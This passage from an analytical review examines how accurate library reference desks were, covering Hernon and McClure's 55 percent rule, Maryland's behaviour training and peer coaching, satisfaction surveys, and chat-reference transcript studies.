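People had much better reason to believe an answer from the Maryland libraries than one given in Hernon and McClure's test, although the Maryland libraries had the lower fill rate. Under the first section's assumptions, checking is worthwhile if a source is right less than 75 percent of the time, so of the three tests, only Hernon and McClure's produced answers that needed checking.

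The comparison is approximate. Counting Maryland's partial answers as wrong would lower its 91 percent to 86. Hernon and McClure's breakdown has no separate category for referrals, which staff made in about 17 percent of interactions, so some people who received wrong data may also have been referred to a better source. Their questions about government publications may also have led staff to give wrong answers confidently more often than Paskoff's questions did.

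Dudak proposes abandoning the idea of half-right reference. She counts a reply as correct whenever Maryland staff named a source containing the answer, gave directions within the library that led to it, or sent the person to an outside source. On this scoring, the libraries were correct 80.7 percent of the time. She is right that these replies were not wrong answers, but counting them all as successes goes too far, because a person who leaves with the name of a book has not necessarily found the answer in it.

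In earlier research by Charles Bunge, which Elzy and colleagues cite, users got a correct answer 47 percent of the time when a busy librarian only directed them to suitable sources, 59 percent when a busy librarian helped with the search, and 65 percent when a librarian with time to spare helped. If 47 percent of the Maryland users who received only a source or an outside referral had found the answer, the total would have been about 71 percent. That is a guess, since Bunge's figures come from different libraries, but it is more realistic than assuming that all of these users succeeded.

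### Helpfulness and accuracy at Illinois State

The Illinois State test, in which 19 librarians each received about ten questions, shows how hard it is to settle on one number. The librarians gave complete and correct answers in 30.5 percent of cases. The share counted as acceptable help rises to 58 percent with the 50 cases in which the librarian led or directed the student to a source containing the answer, and three successful referrals. Adding suitable referrals to the card catalogue or another floor raises it to 64 percent, and adding partial answers raises it to 67 percent.

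Only ten of the 190 replies were outright wrong answers. In another 26, the librarian sent the student to an unsuitable source, person or part of the library. Such a referral wastes the student's time and may suggest that no answer exists, but it does not create a false belief about the question.

When the researchers presented the results, many of the library's staff objected to the scoring because they believed that an academic librarian should teach students to find answers and not simply supply them (Lancaster, Elzy and Nourie, 1991, *The Diagnostic Evaluation of Reference Service in an Academic Library*). The researchers had deliberately scored from the point of view of a student who wants an answer now.

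The researchers later thought it would have been more logical to give zero for no answer and a negative mark for a wrong one. They had avoided negative marks only to keep the data processing simple.

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much a mistake harms the user, but even a small penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *w* points. Hernon and McClure's libraries then score 61.8 − 24.6*w* per 100 questions, and Maryland's score 54.9 − 5.7*w*. Maryland's score higher whenever *w* is greater than about 0.37, which means a wrong answer does a little over a third as much harm as a right answer does good. The two tests used different questions, so this does not prove that Maryland's librarians were better, but it shows that a fill rate, which in effect sets *w* to zero, is a poor way to rank sources whose mistakes are harmful.

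The students also rated each librarian from 0 to 10 on 24 aspects of manner, such as whether the librarian looked approachable and had a friendly attitude. Because the students did not know the answers, their ratings show that a user could not judge accuracy very well from manner. The correlation between attitude and accuracy was about 0.25, so differences in one accounted for roughly 6 percent of the variation in the other. The librarian rated highest for manner was also the most accurate, but another rated 8.7 was less accurate than the library's average, and one rated only 7.4 was more accurate than average.

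The length of the encounter was no better a guide, since it had almost no relation to accuracy. Librarians who gave a student at least four minutes tended to receive higher ratings for manner, but their patience would not have helped the student judge whether the answer was reliable.

### How much of the rule is left

The critics showed that 55 percent is neither the reference desk's overall success rate nor the probability that a librarian's answer is correct. The remaining 45 percent greatly overstates how often librarians misinformed people in Maryland or in Paskoff's health libraries. Hernon and McClure had called the result a rule, which encouraged readers to apply it far beyond the questions that produced it.

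The tests still found a real problem. Selecting questions can raise the share of failures, but it cannot create them. Even in the ten-question example, the full list leaves users without a correct answer 22.5 percent of the time. Hernon and McClure's librarians gave wrong data 96 times on questions that practising librarians had considered typical, in libraries that held the publications needed to answer them. Comparisons between libraries that were asked the same questions are also still valid, as Hubbertz accepted, if the researchers asked enough questions.

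Users most needed a success rate for each kind of question, but the tests produced few of these. The clearest pattern was that librarians had trouble with facts that had changed recently. Dilevko and Dolan attributed their low success rate partly to how current the information had to be, and recent changes had apparently troubled librarians in Crowley's test too. Both sets of questions may have been hard for other reasons, but a user could still guard against outdated answers by checking the date of the librarian's source.

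## Maryland's retraining of librarians and the profession's wider response

The library profession was slow to act on the tests that Crowley and Childers published in 1971. Dyson (1999), of the Maryland State Department of Education, recalls in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* Hernon and McClure's 1986 complaint that librarians had known about the low scores for some 20 years but had done little to raise them. One likely reason is that the scores contradicted almost everything librarians had read about their own work. Bidwell (2007), in *Voices from the Other Side*, quotes Crowley's remark that the older literature credited reference staff with "amazing speed, accuracy and comprehensiveness". The early tests also gave little indication of why librarians failed, so a library that accepted the result had no obvious remedy. In 1985, Crowley was still asking what changes in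 training, policy or practice might help.

### Maryland tests its own libraries

In 1981 several Maryland library administrators asked the state's Division of Library Development and Services for help measuring how well their reference desks performed. The Division tried Crowley and Childers's method in five library systems, and the results interested so many other directors that it ran the 1983 statewide survey. Staff answered about 55 percent of the survey's 2,400 questions correctly. Of the state's 24 public library systems, 22 chose to take part. At each of 60 branches, proxies asked 20 questions by telephone and 20 in person. The Division considered the questions moderately difficult.

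The Division also looked for factors associated with correct answers. According to Dyson, the size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the desk was and how long the librarian spent on the question made no difference. This may be partly because the test questions could be answered from a few basic reference books, so a small branch that owned those books was as well equipped as a large one. Harder questions might have favoured larger collections, as the earlier tests of academic libraries suggested.

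Correct answers were associated with how the librarian dealt with the user. *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department* (Arthur, 1990) summarises the results that Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published in 1985. Librarians answered correctly more often when they probed, paraphrased the question, asked open questions, seemed interested in the question and comfortable with it, and followed up afterwards.

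Some of these behaviors may be results of success rather than causes of it. A librarian who already knows where to find the answer will look more comfortable, and one who has found an answer may be more likely to ask whether it is complete. Paraphrasing and open questions are more plausible causes of success because they come before the search.

### The model reference behaviours

The Division turned its findings into a list of "Model Reference Behaviors", and libraries elsewhere adopted its approach. A checklist of the same name appears in the Ohio Library Council's *Module 3*, part of an online course for reference staff. The table gives the checklist's eight groups of behaviors and an error each could prevent.

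| Behaviour | What the librarian does | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approachability | Smiles, makes eye contact, greets the user | The user leaves without asking |
| Comfort | Speaks in a relaxed tone, goes with the user to the source | The user goes alone and misses the answer |
| Interest | Gives full attention, makes attentive comments | The user cuts the explanation short |
| Listening | Does not interrupt, paraphrases, clarifies | The librarian answers a different question |
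| Inquiring | Asks open questions, verifies the request | The librarian takes a vague request at face value |
| Searching | Looks for the answer, tries other sources, offers referrals | The librarian guesses, or gives up after one book |
| Informing | Speaks clearly, checks understanding, cites the source | The user mishears the answer or cannot check it |
| Follow-up | Asks "does this completely answer your question?" | The user leaves with half an answer |

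Several of these errors also occurred at Brigham Young University in Utah, which had moved its librarians off the reference desks in 1986 and put student assistants there. The next year, 15 library employees posed as users and asked the students 75 questions. Christensen, Benson and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service* (1989) that the students gave a complete, correct answer or a suitable referral only 36 percent of the time.

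The students tried to clarify 31 of the 52 questions that needed it. They did worst when users sounded sure of what they wanted but had a more specific need, as with "Where is your poetry?", and probed only five of ten such requests. They answered 14 questions without opening any source, and none of those answers was both complete and correct. When they gave the user a source and explained how to use it, five of ten users got a complete answer, compared with two of 16 when they gave no explanation. The numbers are small, but the results fit the Maryland findings.

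The paraprofessionals who supervised these students rated the students' ability to give effective service at 4.2 out of 5, while the subject librarians, who worked with them less closely, rated it at 2.7. Working alongside the students evidently did not reveal how often they were right.

None of the listed behaviours protects the user from a mistake in the reference book itself, and only citing the source lets the user check for one.

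### Three days of training and a colleague to watch

The Division used this list to build a three-day workshop, "Better Communication Equals Better Reference", and trained more than 200 staff from 14 library systems. Participants took turns as librarian, user and observer, using questions that real users had asked. They also had assignments before the workshop and between sessions.

The designers expected much of this to fade once people were back at work, so they added a behaviour checklist, individual action plans, and coaching by managers and peers. Dyson calls peer coaching the cornerstone of the training. In the version Arthur describes, a librarian picks a colleague they trust and the two write a contract naming the skills to practise. The colleague then watches the librarian at the desk and reports what they saw. A supervisor could do the same, but staff may be reluctant to try something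 they are still bad at in front of a coach who will also appraise them.

Temple University in Philadelphia adopted peer coaching in 1989. About half of the reference staff took an active part all semester and said it made them more aware of how they questioned users. The coaching was awkward to schedule, and users kept asking the coaches for help when the desk was busy. Temple judged the programme only by participants' comments, which show that librarians would accept coaching but not that it made them more accurate.

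A coach can see whether a librarian paraphrased the question but usually can't tell whether the answer was right. Maryland's librarians therefore got regular feedback on how they handled questions, but feedback on accuracy had to come from the Division's surveys.

### Whether the training worked

The Division then ran a second survey in the same 60 branches. Staff it had trained answered more than 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for other staff. Dyson says analysis of the data showed that the training caused the difference.

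The 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the second survey was as large as the first and only a fifth of its questions reached trained staff, the margin of error would be about 4 points. It might be twice that because the proxies repeated the same questions, but that would still be much smaller than the gap.

The trained librarians may have been better to begin with, which is harder to rule out. Dyson does not mention assigning staff to the training at random, and the 14 systems that took part may have had keener managers or more capable staff. She reports anecdotal evidence that supervisors in the best-performing library strongly supported the new behaviours, and such supervisors might have raised accuracy without a workshop.

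Comparing how much each group improved would deal with a difference in starting points. Let *a* be the 1983 score of the staff who later took the training and *b* the score of those who did not. The estimated effect of the training is then

(77 − *a*) − (60 − *b*).

If both groups started at 55 percent, the trained group gained 22 points and the other group 5, so the effect of the training is 17 points. But if the future trainees received a third of the 1983 questions and scored 65 percent while the rest scored 50, the overall score would still be 55, the gains would be 12 and 10 points, and the effect would be only 2. Dyson gives only the overall score for 1983, which fits either case. The second case is rather extreme, so the training probably helped, but 17 points is best read as the top of a plausible range. Even comparing the two groups' gains would not remove the effect of managers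 who became keener between the two surveys.

The agency that designed the training also ran and analysed the surveys. Because most of the questions had definite answers, it had less room to skew the results in its own favour than a library that asks users whether they are happy. Scorers still had to decide whether a partial answer counted, and Dyson does not say whether they knew which librarians had taken the training.

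Results from Columbus, Ohio, strengthen the case somewhat. The city's library system tested its staff in 1989, then put all its reference staff through workshops modelled on Baltimore's. According to the University of Scranton's newsletter article *Style Training* (1995), the score rose from 66 percent in 1989 to 76 in 1991 and 86 in 1993. Because the training was compulsory, the improvement can't be due to keen librarians volunteering for it. But Columbus had no untrained comparison group, and the article describes the 1989 figure as a rate of "answered questions and patron satisfaction", so it may not measure quite the same thing as the later scores. The Maryland and Columbus studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

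Even if the training caused the whole improvement, it may have produced many more full answers without making each one much more trustworthy. Only 5.7 percent of replies in 1983 were wrong answers, so if the trained staff started near the state average, eliminating every wrong answer would account for only about 6 of the 22 points they gained. The rest must have come from giving a full answer where they had previously stopped short. If their rate of wrong answers stayed the same, right answers rose only from about 91 to 93 percent of all right and wrong answers.

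### Maryland up to 1994, and its imitators

The state made complete and correct answers a goal of its library plan for 1986 to 1991. The Division ran a third survey, which also covered the effects of peer coaching, and a fourth in 1994. Library staff received more than 11,000 questions across the four surveys. Dyson gives no overall percentage for 1994, but says the lowest-scoring library system that year did better than the highest-scoring one in 1983.

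The lack of overlap between the 1983 and 1994 scores is a stronger result than it may seem. In 1983 the average system received about 110 questions, so its score had a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Chance variation of that size spreads out the scores in both years, which makes the two ranges more likely to overlap. However, easier questions in 1994 could have raised every system's score, and Dyson does not say whether the Division reused the old questions.

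Dyson admits that "our users may not have noticed the difference". If she is right and users trusted the desk as much in 1994 as in 1983, their trust can't have matched the desk's accuracy in both years.

Maryland was still teaching the three-day course in 2002, and libraries in other states had based courses on it. Nextgov's *E-learning aimed at librarians* (2002) reports that a coalition of Maryland libraries was developing an online version because many libraries found it hard to release staff for three days. Small and rural libraries had the most trouble, since their staff also had to travel to the training site. These staffing and travel problems are one reason a method that seemed to work did not spread further.

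### The case against secret tests

Many librarians rejected hidden tests altogether. Besides the complaints about privacy and artificial questions, Bidwell records an argument by a critic named Bailey, who said that Hernon and McClure could have followed the brightest librarians around until they gave a wrong answer. But the researchers asked a fixed set of questions and counted right answers as well as wrong ones. Hults replied to Bailey that the librarians had failed tests given during their normal work.

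Burton made a better objection in a 1990 review, which was that a score does not show why a librarian went wrong and so is a poor guide to what training should cover. It also doesn't account for the policy of a library that prefers to teach users how to find things. But Burton did not oppose testing. He asked whether giving people wrong information was any more ethical than observing staff in secret, and why libraries did not guarantee that 80 or 90 percent of their answers would be accurate. With such a guarantee, users would have known roughly how far to trust the reference desk.

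Maryland had already partly met Burton's main objection by recording what librarians did as well as whether they were right. A library that disliked using scores alone could have done the same.

Dilevko, in *Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service and Individual Responsibility*, asked whether the opposition was a way to distract from serious shortcomings. He had studied reference service for government documents across Canada and doubted that librarians had enough general and specialist knowledge. He argued that if they would not take responsibility for improving it, the profession should seriously consider certifying them and making them requalify.

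Dyson blamed wrong answers mainly on librarians' failure to apply the model behaviours consistently. The difference between them may come partly from the questions. Good listening helps a lot when the answer is in a standard almanac, but much less when the librarian has never heard of the government programme the user is asking about.

### Guidelines based on what users perceive

In 1992 the president of the ALA division now called RUSA set up a committee to write guidelines for reference staff. The division approved the *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Services Professionals* in January 1996. In the introduction, the committee conceded that librarians gave correct answers "only slightly more than one-half of the time". It argued that accuracy on factual questions could not be the only measure, because librarians often advise on how to search and have no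 specific answer to give.

The guidelines cover approachability, interest, listening and inquiring, searching, and follow-up, and they overlap heavily with Maryland's list. Both include making eye contact, rephrasing the question, using open questions and asking whether the answer is complete. But Maryland had chosen behaviours associated with correct answers, while the ALA committee looked for behaviours "that could be correlated with positive patron perceptions". A library would therefore have to test Maryland's list by sending proxies to ask questions with known answers, and the committee's by asking users whether they were satisfied.

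Later research mostly took the second course. Kwon and Gregory, in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction* (2007), compared 422 online chats with users' survey responses to see whether librarians who followed the guidelines left people more satisfied. *Using the Wisconsin-Ohio Reference Evaluation Program (WOREP) to Improve Training* (2007) describes how attention to staff behaviour improved ratings of service quality at Pennsylvania State University. Saxton and Richardson, whose high accuracy figure came from real questions, found, according to Bidwell, that librarians who followed the guidelines helped users find what they needed. Behaviour that pleases users therefore seems to partly overlap with behaviour that leads to right answers.

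Libraries adapted the guidelines to their own needs. Boston Public Library's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2001) added an instruction, missing from the 1996 list, to give the complete source of any information. A 2004 revision extended the guidelines to email and chat. The text reproduced in the National Archives' *Guidelines of the Successful Reference Interview* also has librarians name the resources they used, so that people can learn to answer similar questions themselves. Naming the resources also lets people check the answer, though the guidelines do not give that as a reason.

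Accuracy became less prominent in the guidelines over time. The introduction that ALA approved in 2013 no longer mentioned the score of slightly more than half, although the section on searching still referred to behaviour that leads to "accurate results". RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), a draft of the next revision, changed the phrase to "worthwhile results", added a section on inclusion and described reference work as collaborative learning.

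### Reasons for teaching users and measuring satisfaction

Academic librarians had good reasons to value teaching as well as correct answers. A student who learns to use a database can answer later questions without help, and universities exist partly to teach such skills. Norlin (2000), in *Reference Evaluation*, collected the views of students at the University of Arizona through surveys, visits to the desk and group discussions. Most preferred to hear which databases or books to start with, and very few wanted staff to do their research for them.

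Librarians' manner matters too, because people who are afraid to approach a reference desk won't get help there. Some international students told Norlin's team that they had stayed away after hearing bad reports from other students. Tests that use proxies miss this problem because the proxies ask every question they are given.

Librarians at the University of Illinois-Springfield also needed evidence of good teaching to win tenure. *Assessment of reference instruction as a teaching and learning activity* describes a questionnaire that two of them, Denise Green and Janis Peach, devised for users. In 2000, 92 percent of respondents agreed that they had learned something new about doing research. The librarians gave the form only to people with fairly complex questions. They did not test what anyone had learned, so the result depends on users' impressions as much as the glowing surveys of the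 1960s did.

Follow-up was one of the behaviours associated with correct answers in Maryland, but Norlin found that in Arizona, staff who followed up received higher marks overall even when their answers were wrong. A library that looked only at its ratings therefore could not tell whether it was becoming more accurate or merely better liked.

The charge that the profession avoided the problem is therefore partly fair. Librarians were right that a fill rate could not measure advice, teaching or a welcoming manner, and the guidelines may well have improved accuracy as a side effect. But neither point was a reason to stop testing the factual answers that libraries still gave, and Maryland had measured behaviour and accuracy together for a decade.

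### Accuracy testing today

The training has lasted better than the tests. According to the Ohio Library Council's *Credits, Copyright and Permissions*, Ohio put its course online in 2000, and the state's library association reviewed the course every year until 2015 and rewrote it in 2016. The American Library Association's *Reference Training Tools* page still recommends the course.

By contrast, the profession's national standards do not visibly include routine accuracy testing. None of the current reference standards listed in RUSA's *Documents by Topic* has a title that concerns it. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which the division approved in September 2025, include evaluating books and databases for accuracy. For librarians' own help, the competencies call for performance measures developed by the profession, with the behavioural guidelines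 as the only example. Individual libraries may still send disguised questioners to their own desks, as Columbus did, but they would do so on their own initiative.

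## Whether library users noticed wrong answers

Most libraries did not routinely test the accuracy of their answers, so the main check on a reference desk was what users thought of them. Users can tell when a librarian finds nothing or hands them a book on the wrong subject. A wrong answer is harder to spot, since it looks like a right one and users don't already know the answer. Someone given an old address for a government agency has no reason to doubt it until their letter comes back.

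In *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success*, Bunge gives two reasons why users say they are satisfied with inaccurate, incomplete or outdated information. They often do not know what a good librarian could have given them, and they appreciate any attention and help. He thinks librarians exaggerate the second reason. In a trial at 15 academic libraries, users' ratings of the information and of the service formed two separate groups, so people can evidently tell a pleasant encounter from a useful one, but that does not enable them to recognize a wrong answer.

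Incomplete answers are also hard to spot. At Brigham Young University, where student assistants staffed the desks, proxies got answers to 55 of their 75 questions. According to Christensen and colleagues, 24 of the answers were correct and complete, 19 were correct but incomplete, and 12 were wrong. More than half were wrong or incomplete, though many would have looked fine to a real user. Some assistants said they cut their help short when someone else was waiting. About 85 percent of the real users surveyed got help within three minutes, and speed was easier for them to judge than completeness.

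### Manner and confidence

Library users can judge how a librarian treats them, but at Illinois State University a librarian's manner was only weakly related to the accuracy of the answer. When Agosto and Anderton telephoned 25 large library systems, all 25 gave the right date for Valentine's Day, but one staff member laughed rudely at the caller and another snapped the answer. The question originally came from an immigrant who did not know the holiday. Such a person might well have trusted a friendlier voice more, although the friendlier answers were no more accurate.

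A librarian's confidence could also mislead users. When asked for the French word for "chiropractor", one librarian tried Google and announced that the word could not be translated, while another emailed three French translations from a dictionary.

### Answers without a source

A caller who can't judge an answer can still check it if the librarian says where it came from. Staff answered 93.6 percent of Agosto and Anderton's questions correctly but named no source in 68.8 percent of the calls. They gave a complete citation in only seven calls, even though a citation counted as complete if it had just enough detail to find the information again, such as the title and year of a printed book. Most of the other citations were vague, such as "the page for the governors".

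Staff named sources more often for facts that few people know by heart. They did so in 17 of 25 calls about the population of Montana but in only two about Valentine's Day, which a librarian hardly needs to look up. But staff got the French word wrong in five of 25 calls, more often than any other question, and named no source in 18 of the 25, so most of those callers had no source to check.

Calling a second library would not always have helped a user spot a wrong answer. Different librarians gave Montana's population as 902,195, 917,621 and 926,865. All three were correct, because they were official figures for 2000, 2003 and 2004. A caller who heard two of them without a year or a source could reasonably have concluded that one library was wrong.

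For questions this easy, though, accepting the answer was usually sensible. In the first section's example, a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and a check takes five. At 93.6 percent accuracy, not checking wastes about 1.3 minutes on average, and even for the French word it wastes only four. So these callers were not necessarily trusting the desk too much. The lack of sources would matter more for harder questions, or when a mistake would do more harm.

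### Sixty percent success by another measure

The largest body of evidence on what users thought of their answers comes from the Wisconsin-Ohio Reference Evaluation Program, which Bunge developed with Marjorie Murfin. The librarian and the user filled in separate forms for each sampled question, with matching codes so that a computer could compare their accounts. By September 1990, the program had data on some 6,000 questions from 42 public libraries and more than 5,000 from 48 academic libraries. The libraries had volunteered, but the response rate within them was high, with both forms returned for 93 percent of the sampled questions in public libraries and 85 percent in academic ones.

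To avoid the inflated results of earlier surveys, Bunge and Murfin let users report finding only part of what they wanted. They counted a question as a success only if the user had found exactly what they wanted and was completely satisfied with the information.

| Measure | Public libraries | Academic libraries |
|---|---|---|
| User found exactly what they wanted and was completely satisfied | 60% | 56% |
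| Same, plus users who found approximately what they wanted | 71% | 68% |
| Librarian recorded the answer as found | 72% | 68% |
| Librarian and user agreed on whether the answer was found, partly found or not found | 68% | 65% |

The figures in the first row measure whether users were satisfied, so they don't confirm the 55 percent rule, even though they are similar to it. In the hidden tests, researchers compared each reply with an answer they already knew. In the Wisconsin-Ohio programme, nobody checked the answers, and most of the questions were not short factual ones. The programme counted a wrong date as a success if the user was happy with it, and a correct answer as a failure if the user was disappointed.

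Even if both figures applied to the same questions, they would reveal little about whether users noticed errors. Suppose a desk is right with probability *p*, and users are fully satisfied with a share *h* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. The share of fully satisfied users is then

*s* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

When 55 percent of answers are right and users are satisfied with 60 percent of all answers, they might be satisfied with every right answer and only 11 percent of the wrong ones, which would mean they were very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They might equally be satisfied with 60 percent of each, which would mean they couldn't tell the difference. At the other extreme, they could be satisfied with every wrong answer and only 27 percent of the right ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to score each answer and ask the user about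 that same answer.

By the strict measure, librarians recorded success about 12 percentage points more often than users did, so at least some users noticed a shortfall that the librarian had missed. Bunge suggests that a librarian who has tried hard finds it difficult to call the result a failure, and may never have understood what the user needed. Librarians and users agreed on roughly two-thirds of questions, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, because both ticked "found" for most questions.

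In an analysis of 33 public libraries, librarians and users agreed on whether the answer had been found 79 percent of the time in the nine libraries whose users reported the most success, and 64 percent of the time in the nine whose users reported the least. Bunge attributes this difference to better communication. But some of it is automatic, because librarians usually say they found the answer, and users in successful libraries more often say the same. Agreement also doesn't show that the answer was right, since a librarian and a user may both believe an outdated almanac.

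Users' ratings also varied with the librarian's effort. When the librarian only pointed them to a source instead of searching with them, the success rate was about 9 points lower in public libraries and 18 points lower in academic ones. When the librarian was busy, it was about 6 points lower in public libraries and 5 in academic ones. The extra effort may have produced better answers, or users may just have been grateful for the attention. The forms recorded only what users thought of the answers, so they cannot show which.

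Users' reports of success give no consistent sign that education made them more critical of the answers they received. If it had, we would expect more educated users to report less success. In academic libraries, graduate students reported success on 52 percent of their questions, compared with 57 percent for first- and second-year students. But in public libraries the figure was 65 percent for graduate students and 55 percent for high school students. Graduate students probably ask different questions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of education.

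In Whitlatch's survey of users at five academic libraries, 66 percent said they had found what they needed, 75 percent were very highly satisfied, and 57 percent reported both. So about 18 percent were very highly satisfied without having found everything they needed. At least one user did distinguish goodwill from competence, writing that the staff were helpful and did their best, but that some were "not qualified enough".

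### Whether users would go back

In 1989 Joan Durrance proposed judging a reference desk by willingness to return, meaning whether a user would go back to the same librarian with another question. The measure suits requests for advice as well as questions with a single correct answer, and users know their own intentions better than they know whether an answer is correct. Durrance sent library science students to a variety of libraries as proxies for users. Jardine's *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* reports that between 60 and 64 percent of them said they would probably return.

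Researchers at the University of Western Ontario used the same measure for more than a decade. Their project grew out of a teaching exercise (Nilsen 2004, *The Library Visit Study*). Students beginning a library degree took a question that interested them to a Canadian library of their choice, wrote a step-by-step account of what happened and filled in a questionnaire. They said they would return to the same staff member after 65 percent of the 261 visits to reference desks. The researchers counted "not sure" as a failure. The rate was 75 percent for university libraries and 61 percent for public ones. The overall rate rose from 60 percent in 1991–1993 to 69 percent in 1998–2000, though with this many visits the difference could be due to chance.

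The students who would not return typically complained about things they had seen for themselves. The librarian had taken their first question at face value, sent them to a source without checking whether it helped, or failed to ask whether they had found what they wanted. Staff asked a clarifying question in only 49 percent of visits. The Maryland surveys had linked good questioning and follow-up to correct answers, so willingness to return may indirectly reflect accuracy, but Nilsen did not examine whether the answers were correct.

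A few participants did catch errors. In a later part of the study, more advanced students tried libraries' email and chat services, and at least one reported that the answer was wrong and the source misleading. These students had completed a course in reference work, so they were probably better than most users at noticing mistakes. Another student wrote that satisfaction had depended as much on how well the library treated them as on the answer.

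Jardine's own survey, at the University at Albany in 1993, produced a far higher figure. A graduate student behind the reference desk gave questionnaires to users who had just received help. Of the 100 who completed one, 99 said they would return to the same librarian, and 94 said their question had been answered satisfactorily. Of the six who did not say so, five were "very satisfied" with the librarian, and at least five would return, since only one person in the sample would not.

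These six knew they had no satisfactory answer, and three explained that the information was unavailable and the librarian was not to blame. It is quite reasonable to go back to a librarian who admits failure instead of guessing, so these six don't show that users will trust a librarian whatever the result. Users who had believed a false answer would have been among the satisfied 94, and the survey could not identify them.

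Differences between the studies help explain why Jardine's figure was so much higher than the others. The Albany librarians knew about the survey, whereas the staff in Durrance's study did not know about theirs, though the Albany department head expected the librarians to behave normally and Jardine thought they were too busy to do otherwise. The survey missed users who left the area quickly, some of whom may have been unhappy. Durrance and the Ontario researchers also used library students, who were probably stricter about technique than ordinary users. The true figure for the general public may lie between Jardine's and the others, but 99 percent at one library over two weeks is a poor basis for estimating it.

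Jardine found that the librarian's manner mattered to people who believed they had their answer. About a quarter of them were less than "very satisfied", and this group on average rated the librarians lower on every trait, including knowledge. The survey cannot show whether a cold manner made librarians seem less knowledgeable, or whether users who doubted a librarian's knowledge found the rest of the encounter less pleasant.

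Robert Hauptman, in *Letters* (1996), objected that satisfaction is not success. He imagined a man who needs a snow shovel, finds the shop sold out and leaves delighted with a bag of cheap grass seed. The missing shovel resembles an unanswered question, because the man knows he does not have it. The seed is closer to a wrong answer, because when an interviewer outside the shop asks whether he is satisfied, he does not know that much of it will no longer grow by planting time.

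### Whether users did go back

People who say they would return are expressing an attitude or an intention, and Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies that their behaviour may differ. Hurley (2021), in *Repeat Users of Chat Reference*, measured how often people returned to one research university's live online chat with librarians. Only 28 percent of users came back after their first session, but they accounted for 62 percent of all sessions and averaged about four each.

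Neither a user's rating of the first chat, the waiting time, nor which librarian helped predicted whether the user would return. Return was linked instead to how long the session lasted, where on the library's website it began, and whether the user was, for example, a student or a member of staff. If these results hold for other libraries, satisfaction scores are a poor predictor of reliance.

Many of the other 72 percent may have had no further question, perhaps because the first answer was good enough, so their absence does not show that they had caught the librarians in errors. A return visit also does not show that the first answer was right, since a user who never discovered a mistake would have no reason to stay away.

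### Whether the public heard of the 55 percent rule

The 55 percent rule became famous among librarians, and in 1995 Jardine called it something of a cliché in library literature. But researchers do not seem to have asked library users whether they knew of it, or tested whether people who learned about it used libraries less or checked answers more. There is also no sign that press coverage brought it to a wide audience. The public probably never had the chance to adjust its trust to the figure.

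Nilsen cites a small 2002 study in which Ruppel and Fagan asked 52 students in a library skills course at Southern Illinois University why they usually did not seek help at library desks. Staff looked too busy or unwilling to help, according to 29 percent, and 23 percent felt stupid for not already knowing. Only 10 percent, or about five students, doubted that the person at the desk would know the answer.

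People kept using the desks, but this does not prove that they trusted them too much. If someone could find only 30 percent of answers alone, a desk that found 55 percent would be worth asking, even if they knew and believed the 55 percent rule. Many users wanted help with a search, which the rule did not cover. Others may have treated the answer as a lead and checked it later.

To show that trust was misplaced, researchers would have had to ask users how often they expected the desk to be right, then compare their answers with its accuracy on the same kinds of question. Maryland had much of the accuracy data, but Dyson's only evidence about users is her impression that they may not have noticed the improvement.

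## Chat reference services and Wikipedia

A spoken answer at the reference desk leaves no record, so researchers who wanted to check it had to pose as users and write it down themselves. From the mid-1990s, some libraries also answered questions by live online chat. Most chat software stores the transcript, so, as Pomerantz and colleagues point out, evaluators can study real questions without posing as users. Wikipedia's volunteers answered questions on pages that anyone could read.

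### Reading the transcripts

Stored chats made it easier for librarians to review each other's work. A colleague coaching at a reference desk could seldom tell whether an answer was right, but someone reading a transcript had time to look it up. Pomerantz and colleagues had 38 North Carolina librarians each review 12 chats from a statewide service, none from the reviewer's own library. The reviewers rated the service highly overall. They found the state's librarians more engaged with users than the contractor's staff who also answered chats, but no more skilled at research.

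Transcripts also let researchers score answers to real questions. Arnold and Kaske (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of a Chat Service*, examined all 351 chats from one university's service between January and August 2002. The chats contained 419 questions, and librarians answered 91.7 percent of them correctly.

Marie Radford and Lynn Silipigni Connaway studied a much wider range of libraries, using random transcripts from QuestionPoint, an international network whose members answer questions from each other's users. *Seeking Synchronicity* (Radford and Connaway, 2008) used 850 chats from 2004 to 2006 and introduced a coding scheme for the accuracy of answers to ready reference questions. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) added 560 chats from 2010. The share of answers that were correct, complete and cited rose from 78 to 90 percent between the two periods.

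These percentages represent 141 and 151 answers, which implies that the researchers scored about 181 questions from the earlier period and 168 from the later one. The 12-point rise therefore has a margin of error of about 8 points. Radford and Connaway had identified 243 and 179 ready reference questions, so about 62 of the earlier ones and 11 of the later ones have no score. If all of these had failed, the rates would be 58 and 84 percent. If all the unscored early questions had succeeded and all the late ones had failed, both rates would be about 84 percent. That combination is unlikely, so accuracy or citation probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

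Part of the rise may come from librarians citing sources more often, because a correct answer without a citation did not count. At most 31 percent of the calls in Agosto and Anderton's telephone test could have met this standard, because staff so seldom named a source. Citing a source is easier in chat, where the librarian can paste a link.

A link also makes it worthwhile to check more accurate services. In the first section's example, a check took five minutes and was worthwhile only if the service was right less than 75 percent of the time. If a link cuts the check to one minute, that threshold rises to 95 percent, so even a service that is right 90 percent of the time is worth checking. This assumes that the linked page is correct.

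### Why 90 percent is not comparable with 55

The chat transcripts are weak evidence that chat librarians were far more accurate than the desk staff behind the 55 percent rule. The transcripts contain real questions, many of them easy, and Saxton and Richardson had found a similarly high figure for real questions at ordinary reference desks. By 2010 librarians could also search the web, which did not exist when Hernon and McClure ran their test.

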